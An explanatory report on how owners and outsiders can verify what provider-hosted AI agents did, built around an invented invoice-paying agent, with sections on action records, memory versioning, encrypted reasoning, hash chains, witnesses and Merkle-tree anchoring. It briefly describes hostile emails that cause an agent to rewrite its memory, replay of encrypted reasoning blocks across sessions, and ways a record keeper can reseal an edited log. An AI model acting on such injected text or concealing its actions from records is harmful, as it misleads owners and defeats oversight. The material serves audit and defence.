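# Verifying cloud AI agents: action records, open checking procedures and changes to agent state

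## What is a cloud agent, and what would an independent check have to show?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The model reads its instructions and a log of what has happened so far, chooses an action (search a mailbox, run some code, make a payment), gets the result and chooses again. A cloud agent runs on a company's servers instead of the user's computer. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, call this the dominant way to deploy agents and name Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Databricks and Amazon among the companies that sell it.

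An agent's owner is the person or organisation that configures it and for whom it acts. The provider is the company that runs the agent service. An outsider is anyone else with a reason to check the agent, such as a customer, a researcher or a court. Because the owner does not control the machines, the owner mostly knows only what the provider displays about the agent, and an outsider usually knows even less. This becomes a problem when something goes wrong. If a payment goes to the wrong account, for example, the evidence is on the machines whose behaviour is in dispute, and the provider may stand to lose from what it shows.

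### The parts of a cloud agent

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, split a hosted agent into separate parts to make it reliable. Their first design put everything into one container (a sealed-off compartment on a server), so when the container failed, the whole session was lost. The later design separates the harness, the program that calls the model and passes its tool calls on, from the sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files. The log of events sits outside both. The design also keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox, because code that the model writes could otherwise read them.

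According to Anthropic's documentation, the owner of such an agent chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and picks the tools, and can run the sandbox either in Anthropic's cloud or on their own machines. Anthropic supplies the harness, and its *Claude Managed Agents overview* advertises that customers need not build their own agent loop, tool execution or runtime.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
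|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input text into output text | The company that makes or hosts the model; the owner only picks a model by name |
| Harness | Assembles the model's input, calls tools, stores results | The provider |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the agent's task and limits | The owner writes them; the provider stores them, and its harness can add to them |
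| Memory | Files that the agent reads and writes across sessions | The agent, the owner and the provider |
| Transcript | Log of the messages, tool calls and results in a session | The harness adds to it; the owner can delete it; the provider runs the storage |
| Tools | Programs and outside services that the agent calls, with the descriptions the model reads | The owner picks them; whoever runs a tool can change what it does |
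| Runtime | The software and hardware on which the model and harness run | The provider, or the cloud company whose machines it rents |

The last column lists who has the technical means to make a change. Being listed is not evidence of misuse. Bodea and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for Omega, their system for running agents in protected hardware, using separate colours for the cloud operator, the model provider and the other parties. In commercial services, one company often fills several of those roles.

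The transcript can differ from the text that the model reads, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task outgrows that limit, the harness drops old tool results or replaces part of the log with a summary. Anthropic keeps the full log in storage and lets the harness transform events before passing them to the model. So even a complete transcript may not show a checker what the model read when it chose an action.

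An agent's memory and transcript are part of the agent state, which is everything that carries over from one step to the next and can affect what the agent does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts as state not only memories in the usual sense but also permissions, credentials, open commitments and the conditions that trigger an action. It includes these because stored data can authorise actions. A saved preference can fill in the details of a tool call without anyone noticing, and a saved credential can keep giving access long after the owner meant to revoke it.

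### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a furniture maker has a cloud agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads the amount and bank account on each emailed invoice, then opens a memory file that lists one approved account per supplier. If the invoice's account matches the approved one, the agent pays. Otherwise, it asks the bookkeeper, who is the only person allowed to approve changes to the file.

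The furniture maker is the owner, and the company that hosts the agent is the provider. A timber merchant still waiting to be paid would be an outsider. The set-up is ordinary. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service in which each memory has a path, like a file on a disk, and the owner can edit it directly through a web console or a programming interface. The service also stores an unchangeable version after each edit.

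One line in that file decides where thousands of pounds go, and there are three places an unwanted change to it could come from.

An intruder could make the change. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier distinguishes read attacks, in which someone learns a person's data, from write attacks, in which someone adds to or changes the data. He argues that the industry has never properly solved the problem of write attacks. A fraudster might steal the bookkeeper's password, or send an email that causes the model to change the merchant's bank details. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, so the payment may come much later.

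The agent could also do this itself, without an attacker. While tidying the file, it might treat two suppliers with similar names as the same firm and merge their entries. Ding and colleagues list this kind of loss among the risks of stored state, where a summary keeps the general meaning but drops the exact identifier that a later action needs.

The provider may also change the agent, and it need not be dishonest to do so, since providers change their systems for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had built resets into its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its text limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became unnecessary. Anthropic expects harnesses to keep changing in this way, so an owner who tested an agent in spring may be running a rather different one by autumn. A provider could also have a motive to tamper, for instance if its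 own mistake had misdirected the money and it would have to pay compensation.

The provider is the hardest of the three to check because it also keeps the records. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes this problem as "the witness is also the suspect", because whoever controls the runtime can produce false records that pass every signature check.

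### Hashes and signatures

Most methods for checking records use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. With SHA-256, a common method, it is always 64 characters long, whether the data are one line or a year of transcripts. In *Cryptographic hash function*, the US standards institute, NIST, requires that nobody using an approved method be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find data that produce a given hash or two different pieces of data with the same hash. NIST adds in its hash standard that any change to the data will very probably change the hash. So the bookkeeper could compute the hash of the accounts file on Monday, write it down, and compute it again on Friday. If the two match, the file is the same. But the Monday hash has to be stored where a forger can't reach it, because anyone can compute a hash, and a forger with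 access to both the file and the stored hash could replace both.

A digital signature lets others confirm that the holder of a particular key signed exactly the data they received. The signer has two related keys, one private and one public. A program hashes the data and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) stresses that this depends on the private key staying secret. A more important limit for cloud agents is that a signature on a false statement is as valid as one on a true statement. If the provider signs the action record (the ordered list of what the agent did, with inputs, results and times), the signature helps against an intruder who edits the record later and stops the provider from disowning what it signed, but it doesn't stop the provider from signing a false record.

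### Five claims

*Right to History* (2026) asks how people who delegate work to agents can know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within authorised bounds. For a cloud agent, meeting those needs requires checking five separate claims. Each claim below is paired with a failure at the furniture maker that checks of the other four would miss.

1. **Nobody altered the action record.** Every entry still reads as it did when the harness wrote it. Suppose the agent paid the timber merchant on Friday, two days late, and someone with access to the storage later changes the time on that entry to Tuesday. The entry is still there, so the record is complete. The right model and software ran and the accounts file was current. Only a check of the record's integrity would catch the edit.

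2. **The record is complete.** Every action has an entry. Suppose the bank is slow to answer, the harness sends the payment a second time, and the code for repeat attempts writes nothing to the log. The merchant gets paid twice and the record shows one payment. Nobody has touched the entries, and the harness is the declared one, bug included. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, find that retries, fallbacks and approvals are among the things that current agent logs most often leave out.

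3. **The named model produced the outputs.** Suppose the provider is short of capacity and sends the agent's requests to a smaller model under the same name. The smaller model misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 and the agent pays £8,150 instead of £3,150. The record faithfully lists a payment of £8,150. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) treats this check as separate from the rest for a reason that also runs the other way: an agent that provably runs its declared model can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

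4. **The declared software ran.** "Software" here means the harness and the programs around it, leaving the model's weights to claim 3. Suppose the declared harness gives the model the whole invoice, but the version in use cuts each invoice to its first page to save money. A credit note on page three goes unread and the agent overpays. The genuine model gave a reasonable answer to the input it got, and the record correctly shows a one-page input.

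5. **The agent acted on the latest state its owner authorised.** On Monday the merchant warns that criminals have taken over its old bank account, and the bookkeeper enters the new one. On Wednesday a disk fails and the provider restores the accounts file from Sunday's backup. On Thursday a fake invoice with the old account number arrives, the number matches the file, and the agent pays. Every line of the restored file is genuine, and the bookkeeper did once approve it. It is merely out of date. Replacing current state with an older version that was once valid is known as rollback.

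Nian and colleagues similarly split the question of what an auditor needs from a record into five conditions for a defensible audit, and argue that each can fail while the other four hold. The conditions cover the integrity of the evidence and whether the record allows an auditor to decide that a rule was broken and who was responsible, but none is about which model ran. With a cloud agent, an auditor first has to establish whether the machine behind the record was the one the owner thinks it was.

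The claims do not all rest on equally firm ground. Claim 1 comes closest to mathematics. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose signed records for the numbers in research papers and extend the idea to agents. They write the core requirement as an inequality. Let R be the record that an observing program made during the run, and let R′ be whatever record somebody presents afterwards, with signature σ′. Then

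Pr[ Verify(R′, σ′) = 1 and R′ ≠ R ] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature and ε₂ the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero with current methods, so a false record has almost no chance of passing as the original. But R contains only what the observer saw. The merchant's second payment never reached the log, so it isn't in R, and the inequality holds anyway.

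Claim 2 therefore has to rest on how the system was built. Keita and Homan call a record complete "by construction" when no designated action can take effect before its entry exists, and they rule out the easier alternative of instructing the agent to log its own actions. *Proof of Execution* (2026) likewise separates cryptographic assumptions from deployment assumptions, and ranks completeness as the strongest deployment assumption. An outsider can check a signature on their own computer, but to check whether the agent had another route to the bank, they need information about machines that belong to someone else.

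Checking claim 5 requires a written record of what the owner authorised, and often there is none. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that many agents leave authorisations buried in ordinary conversation. If the bookkeeper approved the merchant's new account by typing "yes, fine, use that one" in a chat window, a checker first has to work out what "that one" referred to. After the researchers changed agents to output explicit records of authorisations and security-relevant actions, their checks detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained any.

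### What makes a checking procedure open

If a provider checked all five claims itself and showed the owner a green tick, the owner would still have to trust the provider. An open verification procedure is a set of published steps, inputs and pass criteria that lets an outsider check a claim without the provider's permission. For claim 1 at the furniture maker, it would need a published format for the record, a published way to compute the record's hash, and a reference hash from the time of the payment, held by someone other than the provider. The check passes if the computed hash matches the reference hash. The timber merchant's lawyer could run it if the furniture maker handed over the record.

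Keita and Homan have implemented the same idea. They require that anyone, including reviewers and later readers, can validate a record with a separate tool and without trusting its author. Their tool, K-Veritas, does this with one command and no account. They also require that a service with no stake in the result keep the signing key. For a cloud agent, the equivalent is that anyone can validate the record without trusting the provider.

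Their review of current practice at computer science conferences shows the limits of weaker substitutes. Checklists ask authors whether they followed good practice, but an author who made up the results can still tick every box. Reviewers of research code test whether it can produce results of the kind in the paper. This doesn't establish whether the code produced the particular numbers reported. Similarly, a provider's demonstration that its agent refuses unknown bank accounts doesn't show the merchant what the agent did on Thursday.

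A checking procedure can be open while the data it checks, such as invoices, stays private. K-Veritas sends its signing service only a 64-character hash, so the service never sees the underlying data. An open check can still be weak. Keita and Homan concede that a compromised operating system can feed their observer false readings, that malicious firmware can do the same at a lower level, and that anyone who stole the service's key could sign anything. They claim only that their software makes faking a result harder, because it takes running real computations or breaking into the core of an operating system instead of just editing text. That is a real obstacle for a lone researcher, but much less of one for a cloud provider, which already controls the operating system.

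### Verifying what happened and judging it

All five claims can be true of a bad payment. Suppose a fraudster posing as the timber merchant phones the bookkeeper with a new account number, the bookkeeper approves it, and the agent pays the fraudster. The record is intact and complete, the right model and software ran, and the accounts file was the latest the owner had authorised. People who agree on every fact can still reach different judgements about whether the agent should have noticed that the new account was in another country, or whether anyone should let an agent make payments of this size.

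Rules that a machine can apply, such as "pay only accounts on the approved list", lie between the facts and the judgement. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes for such a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or nobody can decide from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, it is undecidable however many entries there are. For example, if a log repeats "payment sent, £3,150" a thousand times without account numbers, nobody can tell from it whether any of the payments went to an approved account.

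Asking the agent is not a reliable way to fill such gaps, because its explanation can be fluent without being right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) breaks an action into a chain, from a correctly understood request, through the authority to make it, to an observed result, and argues that the agent's own account verifies none of these links. If the same model is used as judge, whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. The paper puts more weight on evidence that exists apart from the model's account, such as database fields, checksums and transaction receipts. The furniture maker's most obvious evidence is the bank statement, which would show the double payment, the overpayment and the transfer to the old account, but not which model misread the invoice or how an out-of-date file came to be used.

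## What can the owner of a provider-run agent see today?

Whether the furniture maker could investigate a bad payment depends on what the agent's host lets an owner read, export and date. In autumn 2026, three companies covered this in some detail in their developer documentation. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents runs a whole agent for the owner. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells the Responses API, which lets an owner's own software send text to a model and get answers back. In September 2026, OpenAI added a hosted agent service that includes the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presented this service as a public beta. Google Cloud's Memory Bank only stores what an agent should remember.

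For the two companies that host the whole agent, the owner's view looks roughly like this:

| Part | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI's Responses and Agents APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner's own text, in numbered versions | The owner's own text, with the time of the last update; OpenAI adds base instructions |
| Memory | Full text and a dated history of changes, both exportable | Carried over in stored conversations and sessions |
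| Transcript | Events with IDs and times, kept until the owner deletes them | Messages and tool calls; single responses for 30 days by default, conversations for longer |
| Reasoning | Encrypted in Anthropic's general-purpose API | Readable summaries and an encrypted copy |
| Model version | The name the owner picked | The name the owner requested, sometimes with a date in it |
| Serving software | A date that identifies the version of the interface | Public source code for the harness; the processing tier used |

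Owners can be most certain about their own instructions. Anthropic numbers the versions of an agent's configuration, and according to its *Create Session*, each session uses either the latest version or one that the owner names. OpenAI appends the owner's text to the agent's "default base instructions", but none of the 13 fields in the agent description in OpenAI's *Agents* holds that base text. Because the harness is open source, an owner could look for the base text in the public code, but the code wouldn't show which version was running when the agent paid the timber merchant.

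The model's name records only which model the owner asked for, and OpenAI calls the field the "requested model name". Some names include a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, to tell the owner which version to expect. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for that version. After that, an owner can't send it a disputed invoice again to see how it answers.

One field, the service tier, shows what happened rather than what the owner requested. Owners can request a faster or cheaper tier of processing, and the response names the tier OpenAI actually used, which may differ. A provider can therefore build its service to report substitutions, but the owner still has only the provider's statement.

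### The history of an agent's memory

Claude Managed Agents keeps an agent's memory as text files in what Anthropic calls a store. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the version saved after each edit records the time, the kind of change (created, modified or deleted), the text and its SHA-256 hash, and who made the change. The record can identify a person using the web console, an API key (in effect a password for software), a service account (an identity for an automated program) or an agent session. If the accounts file changed on Monday, the bookkeeper could see whether a colleague, the firm's own software or the agent had changed it.

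When the agent makes a change, the version records the session but not the person or key that started it. It also can't show who influenced the agent. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that agents can write to their memory by default, which leaves it open to hostile text in an email or web page. If an email caused a change this way, the history would correctly attribute it to the session. To find the email, the bookkeeper would have to search the session's transcript, where memory reads and writes appear as ordinary tool calls.

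Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days. After that, it may delete the version unless it is one of the recent versions of a file that still exists. Anthropic doesn't specify how many versions count as recent. Deleting a file leaves its history in place for the rest of the 30 days, but deleting the whole store removes everything. If the merchant allows 30 days for payment and complains a week after that, the relevant version may already be gone. An owner who needs a longer history has to export it through the API. Saving a dated copy of the documentation also makes sense because the terms change. The limit was 2,000 files per store in June and has since risen to 10,000.

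Owners can alter a version only by redacting it, which Anthropic offers for removing leaked passwords or personal data. Redaction empties the fields for the text and the file's path, size and hash, but keeps the time and the name of whoever made the change. The current version of a live file can be redacted only after someone writes a new version.

A thief with an API key that has the necessary permissions could enter a false account number on Monday, wait for Thursday's payment, then restore the right number and redact Monday's version. The history would still show that this key made an edit on Monday, but the redaction would have removed the false account number and the hash that could have confirmed that an exported copy was genuine.

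The owner can easily see when memory has been rolled back through the API. Anthropic has no restore command, so the owner fetches the old text and writes it back, which creates another version with a new date. The service's "dreaming" feature, which consolidates scattered memories, writes its results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so the owner can compare the two.

The failed disk in the invoice example is a harder case. The provider replaces stored data underneath the API, and Anthropic keeps the version history itself. A backup from Sunday could restore both Sunday's accounts file and Sunday's history, so the bookkeeper's Monday edit would be missing from both. Anthropic calls versions immutable, but this means that customers can't change them through the API. It doesn't technically prevent the company that runs the database from changing them. An owner who had exported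 Monday's version would notice the difference. Owners who run the sandbox on their own machines are slightly better off, because their software downloads a copy of each store before the agent's tools run, so the tools read files on a disk the owner controls.

Google's Memory Bank, by contrast, saves an unchangeable revision after each edit and keeps it for 365 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. When the service generates a memory itself, for instance from a conversation, the revision also includes the extracted information as it was before the service merged it with older content. That would help the furniture maker find out how two similarly named suppliers came to be recorded as one.

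However, owners can switch revisions off, either for the whole service or for a single request. Anyone with permission to edit a memory this way can therefore do so without leaving a revision. Revisions also stay accessible for at most 48 hours after someone deletes the memory. If a fraudster deleted the merchant's entry on Friday evening and created a new one, the bookkeeper could not see the old entry's history on Monday morning. The console lists each revision's creation time, expiry time, text and context, but not its author.

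### Transcripts, hidden reasoning and compaction

Anthropic lets an owner list a session's events in the order its service processed them. According to Anthropic's *Stream Events*, the events have unique IDs and timestamps, and they include a person's decisions to allow or deny pending tool calls. The timestamps come from Anthropic's clock. If the furniture maker had set the agent up to ask before each payment, the bookkeeper's approvals would appear in this list.

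With OpenAI, the owner has to decide who holds the conversation. A model retains nothing between requests, so each request has to supply the earlier exchange again. OpenAI describes three ways to do this:

- The owner's software keeps the whole conversation and sends it each time.
- The software sends the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI supplies the rest from its servers.
- The software creates a conversation object, a lasting record on OpenAI's servers that stores messages, tool calls and results.

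OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, during which the owner can view them in a dashboard or fetch them through the API. The owner can turn off this storage. Conversation objects have no 30-day limit.

An owner who keeps the conversation has a full copy but can't read all of it. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI returns this reasoning encrypted by default, and only OpenAI can decrypt it. The owner's software stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with the next request, and some models can then use it to produce the next answer. This makes the hidden reasoning part of the agent state, so it can influence the next payment. The owner can read only a summary of it. Providers hide the rest partly to protect their models from being copied.

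Compaction shortens a long history to fit the model's text limit, and hides more of it from the owner. OpenAI's version returns all the user's messages, followed by one encrypted item that replaces the model's replies, tool calls and tool results. If the bookkeeper had typed "ring me before you pay the timber merchant", that message would be kept word for word. But if the bank had replied to a tool call with "this account is closed", the owner couldn't tell whether the shortened history still included the warning.

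In the Agents API, compaction happens automatically as a session nears its limit. The owner can't read the summary it produces by watching the process. According to OpenAI's *Streaming events*, the owner's software gets a progress signal at most once every 30 seconds, with none of the summary's content. Owners can give the compaction step custom instructions, but OpenAI has marked that setting as deprecated, which usually means that a company plans to remove it.

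The Agents API provides a fairly full record of ordinary actions. When an agent runs a command, the owner can see the command, how long it took, whether it exited with an error, and its output if available. When an agent calls an outside tool, the owner can see the arguments and any result. An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a helper with its own context. The messages between them may be encrypted.

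The owner can see less afterwards than the service sends out live. OpenAI explains that after a lost connection, a developer can recover completed work from saved items, but not every intermediate event. It also warns that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded. Marking Thursday's task "completed" would therefore not prove that the bank had accepted the payment. According to the *Agents API*, OpenAI keeps the session's state even if the owner runs the sandbox on their own machines.

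### Green's tests of encrypted reasoning

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing both companies' encrypted reasoning. He had seen an error message about a signature in a reasoning block while connecting an agent to Claude, and he wanted to know why the block had a signature. He published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on his blog, Cryptography Engineering.

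When Green altered the encrypted data and sent it back, the services returned an error every time. He then sent back unaltered blocks in places where they didn't belong. Both companies accepted old blocks in the same session, in other sessions and in other customers' accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across different models, while the Claude models were less tolerant of this. Green infers that each company probably uses a single key to protect model reasoning for all its customers.

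He also tested whether a model would use a block after the service accepted it. He had GPT-5.5 reason about a number in one session, and then he put the resulting block into a new session on a different account. The model gave the same number there without being asked for it, but most replays had no visible effect.

Rejecting altered blocks stops an intruder from rewriting an agent's stored reasoning. But the check covers only a block's contents, not where the block belongs, so a genuine block from last month would pass in today's session. To exploit this, an attacker would need a way to insert data into the requests that the owner's software sends. Green advises developers to guard against this if strangers can type into their application.

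Anthropic calls the protected field a signature, but Green found no sign of an actual digital signature in it. Checking a reasoning block appears to require a secret key that the provider holds. If the furniture maker gave a block to a court, the court would therefore have to ask Anthropic whether it was genuine.

Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI said his report could not be reproduced, and he sent his test scripts too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in the replays but might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green thought this was a fine decision, though he still recommends that both companies stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. He found no serious attack that used the replays. His results come from a short project he did alone, and the services change often, so either company may now handle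 the blocks differently.

### What outsiders can find in public

The timber merchant has no login to any of these services and depends on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collects public information on 30 widely used agents. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a system's tests and known risks. The researchers found agent-specific system cards for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing.

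The count of four is a little uncertain, because the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two such cards. Either way, most developers that publish safety tests report on the underlying model and leave out the harness, the tools and the memory, where most of the failures in the invoice example occurred.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They did not test how the agents behaved. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents. An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing the results. The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, more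 than eight months before OpenAI released the Agents API, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

Staufer and colleagues also found that ten agents showed users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning as they worked, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether an owner can monitor individual runs.

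The index describes one check that an outsider can carry out. ChatGPT Agent signs the requests it sends to websites, and a website can use OpenAI's published key to confirm that a request came from that agent. No other agent in the index did this. If the merchant's website received an order signed in this way, the merchant could verify where it came from without asking OpenAI. The signature wouldn't show which model had produced the order or what was in the agent's memory.

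### Which of the five claims rest on the provider's word?

The owner has only the provider's word for claims 3 and 4, that the named model and the declared software ran. The owner gets a model name and, from OpenAI, source code to read, but neither is evidence of what the provider's machines computed on Thursday.

The owner has to trust the provider on claim 1, that nobody altered the record, for everything the owner hasn't copied. A furniture maker that exports its transcripts and memory versions every evening can later detect changes made to the provider's copy after the export, but not before it. The merchant's lawyer has to trust either the furniture maker's copy or the provider's.

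The owner can test claim 2, that the record is complete, wherever an action leaves a trace outside the provider's systems. A bank statement lists payments, a tool on the owner's server can keep its own log, and a sandbox on the owner's machine can record commands. The owner has only the provider's record of retries inside the harness and messages to subagents.

The bookkeeper can check only part of claim 5, that the agent acted on the latest authorised state. The bookkeeper can open the accounts file today, see when it last changed and compare it with what the firm approved. But the bookkeeper has to take the provider's word for whether the agent received that same file on Thursday, and for what the encrypted reasoning or compacted history added to it.

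## How can anyone tell whether an action record was altered?

Suppose the furniture maker's exported copy of the agent's record dates the timber merchant's payment to Friday, and the provider's copy dates it to Tuesday. A court can't tell from the two files which one was edited. It could if a third party had stored a hash of the record on Friday night. A hash chain makes this practical because one short hash covers a record of any length, and the record can keep growing.

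### Four entries in a chain

A hash chain is a record in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. To add entry i, a program computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h(i−1) is the previous hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. In halo-record, a free package for recording what an agent does, this value is 64 zeros, according to PyPI's *halo-record*, its page in the public directory of Python software.

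Here is part of the invoice agent's record, with invented hashes cut to four characters. In the last column, someone has changed "Friday" to "Tuesday" in entry 2 to hide the late payment.

| Entry | What it records | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: received the timber merchant's invoice, £3,150, due Wednesday | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Friday: paid the timber merchant £3,150 | 7e09 | c5d2 |
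| 3 | Friday: paid the varnish supplier £480 | 19bf | 802e |
| 4 | Friday: emailed the bookkeeper a summary | d673 | 4fa8 |

The hashes of entries 3 and 4 change even though nobody edited those entries, because each hash depends on the one before it. The first mismatch is at entry 2, so a checker also learns where the alteration begins. Someone who had saved only the hash d673 could still tell that something in the four entries had changed.

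For hashes to be comparable, every program has to turn an entry into exactly the same characters before hashing it. If one program writes the date first and another writes the amount first, they get different hashes for the same payment. Halo-record applies a published standard for the order and spacing of the fields, so any other program can repeat the calculation.

However, nothing in the calculation is secret, so a provider that controls the whole record can delete entry 2, link entry 3 directly to entry 1 and recompute the rest. The new record has three entries, with the hashes a41c, 5b70 and e21d. Every link is correct, so the record passes the check. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a news article about the package, describes how an operator could delete an embarrassing day and reseal the chain in the same way.

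Signatures don't solve this problem if the provider holds the signing key. Sahu (2026) warns in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that whoever holds the key can re-sign an edited history from any point forward.

### What a witness can catch

To make alterations detectable, a witness outside the record keeper's control stores the record's length and latest hash. Suppose that at six on Friday evening the witness receives a length of four entries and a latest hash of d673. The following week, the merchant's lawyer gets a copy of the record, recomputes the first four hashes and compares the fourth with the hash the witness stored.

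- If the provider has edited entry 2 and recomputed everything after it, the fourth hash is 4fa8 and the check fails.
- If the provider has deleted entry 2, the record has only three entries, or a later entry has moved up into fourth place. The check fails in both cases.
- If the provider has cut off entry 4, every remaining link is correct, but the record is shorter than the witness's number.
- If the agent has simply added entries since Friday, the first four still produce d673 and the check passes.

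This also settles the dispute between the two copies, because the copy whose fourth hash is d673 is the one that existed on Friday evening. If neither copy has that hash, the deposit can't restore the original.

The witness doesn't protect new entries until the next deposit. Suppose the provider makes a deposit on Friday, and on Saturday the agent pays the wrong account and writes entry 5. If the provider edits that entry on Sunday and makes its next deposit on Monday, the false entry will pass every later check, because Friday's deposit doesn't cover entry 5 and Monday's matches the edited version. More frequent deposits shorten the gap, but a record keeper can always change an entry just before depositing its hash.

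The halo-record page describes what a witness adds as "completeness", which overstates it. A witness can reveal the removal of entries it has already covered, but not an action that was never recorded.

According to PyPI, a company can satisfy itself that its record is intact by running its own witness, but its customers need a witness they have reason to trust. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. If an agent's vendor pays for that service, its customers would still have to decide whether to trust the witness.

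An owner can set up a basic version without the provider's help. The furniture maker could chain its nightly exports together and send the latest hash to someone the merchant also trusts, such as an accountant.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A plain chain is awkward for long records. To show that entry 2 belongs to a record of a million entries, the furniture maker would have to give the lawyer every later entry, most of them about other suppliers, so that the lawyer could recompute the chain to its end.

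A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, a program first hashes each one, giving L1 to L4. It then computes H(L1, L2) and H(L3, L4), and hashes those two results together. The final hash, called the root, depends on all four entries.

To check entry 2 against the root, the lawyer needs the entry and two hashes, L1 and H(L3, L4). The two hashes form an inclusion proof. He computes L2 from the entry, hashes L1 and L2 together, hashes the result with H(L3, L4) and compares the outcome with the root. He can do this without seeing the payment to the varnish supplier.

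Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still starts with everything in an older one. Suppose the record has grown to eight entries by Monday, and the witness still has Friday's root, R₄. The record keeper sends Monday's root, R₈, and one further hash, X, which covers entries 5 to 8. The witness checks that

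H(R₄, X) = R₈

If the record keeper had altered any of the first four entries, it would have to find a value that made the altered record pass the witness's check, which is as hard as breaking the hash function. Checking records of other sizes takes a few more hashes, but the witness never has to read the entries.

A transparency log is a public append-only list that offers both kinds of proof. Its operator signs each new root, and readers can check that nobody has removed or changed an entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

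The operator of such a log can still cheat by showing different histories to different readers, which is called a split view. It could show the furniture maker a log in which the payment went out on Friday and the merchant one in which it went out on Tuesday. Each log would be consistent with itself, so the two readers would find out only by comparing roots. One defence is for several independent witnesses to countersign each root after checking that it extends the one they signed before. A draft for agent records on the site of the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, takes this approach. It defines the registry that keeps the log as "NOT a trusted party", and its witnesses publish their countersignatures where the registry can't remove them.

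### Agent Flight Recorder and NovaFabric

Two preprints from 2026 report tests of complete recording systems. In both, the developers tested their own software, so the results show that the designs can work but are weaker evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with Merkle trees and a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement so that no single company can rewrite it. For each action, their program records eight kinds of information, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what ran and what changed. In their standard set-up, it builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events. It then combines the tree's root M with the value it published for the batch before:

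R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The program publishes only R(t) and a pointer to the previous value. If someone removes a whole batch, the pointer published with the next value no longer matches the value before it.

Storing a hash where the record keeper can't change it is known as anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options, one of which is not to anchor at all:

| Method | Whom or what a checker relies on | What the parties must agree on first | Does the evidence survive if the record keeper disappears? |
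|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The record keeper | Not applicable | No |
| Signed digest: the record keeper signs a hash and hands it over | The signing key | How to identify the signer's key | If someone received the digest |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | If others keep copies |
| Timestamping authority: a service signs a hash with the time it arrived | The authority | Which authority to use | If others keep copies |
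| Public blockchain | The chain staying in operation | Nothing, according to the developers | The published hash does |

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested only the blockchain version, so this comparison comes from reasoning about the designs. They accept that a chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal checks, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper for two firms that already agree on an auditor. They recommend a blockchain for parties that have not agreed on anyone neutral, which is probably the case for the merchant and the agent's provider.

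The "nothing" in the table is a slight overstatement. The operator still has to announce which account it publishes from, because otherwise it could keep a second history under another account and choose between them later. The blockchain also doesn't hold the entries themselves, so if the operator refuses to hand them over, the published hash proves that a record existed but not what it contained.

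The developers tested detection by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. Plain logging detected none of the changes. The hash chain detected every reordering but missed one of ten edits and one of ten deletions, because no later event stores a hash that would reveal a change to the final event. Adding Merkle trees allowed the system to detect all ten edits and all ten deletions. There were no false alarms.

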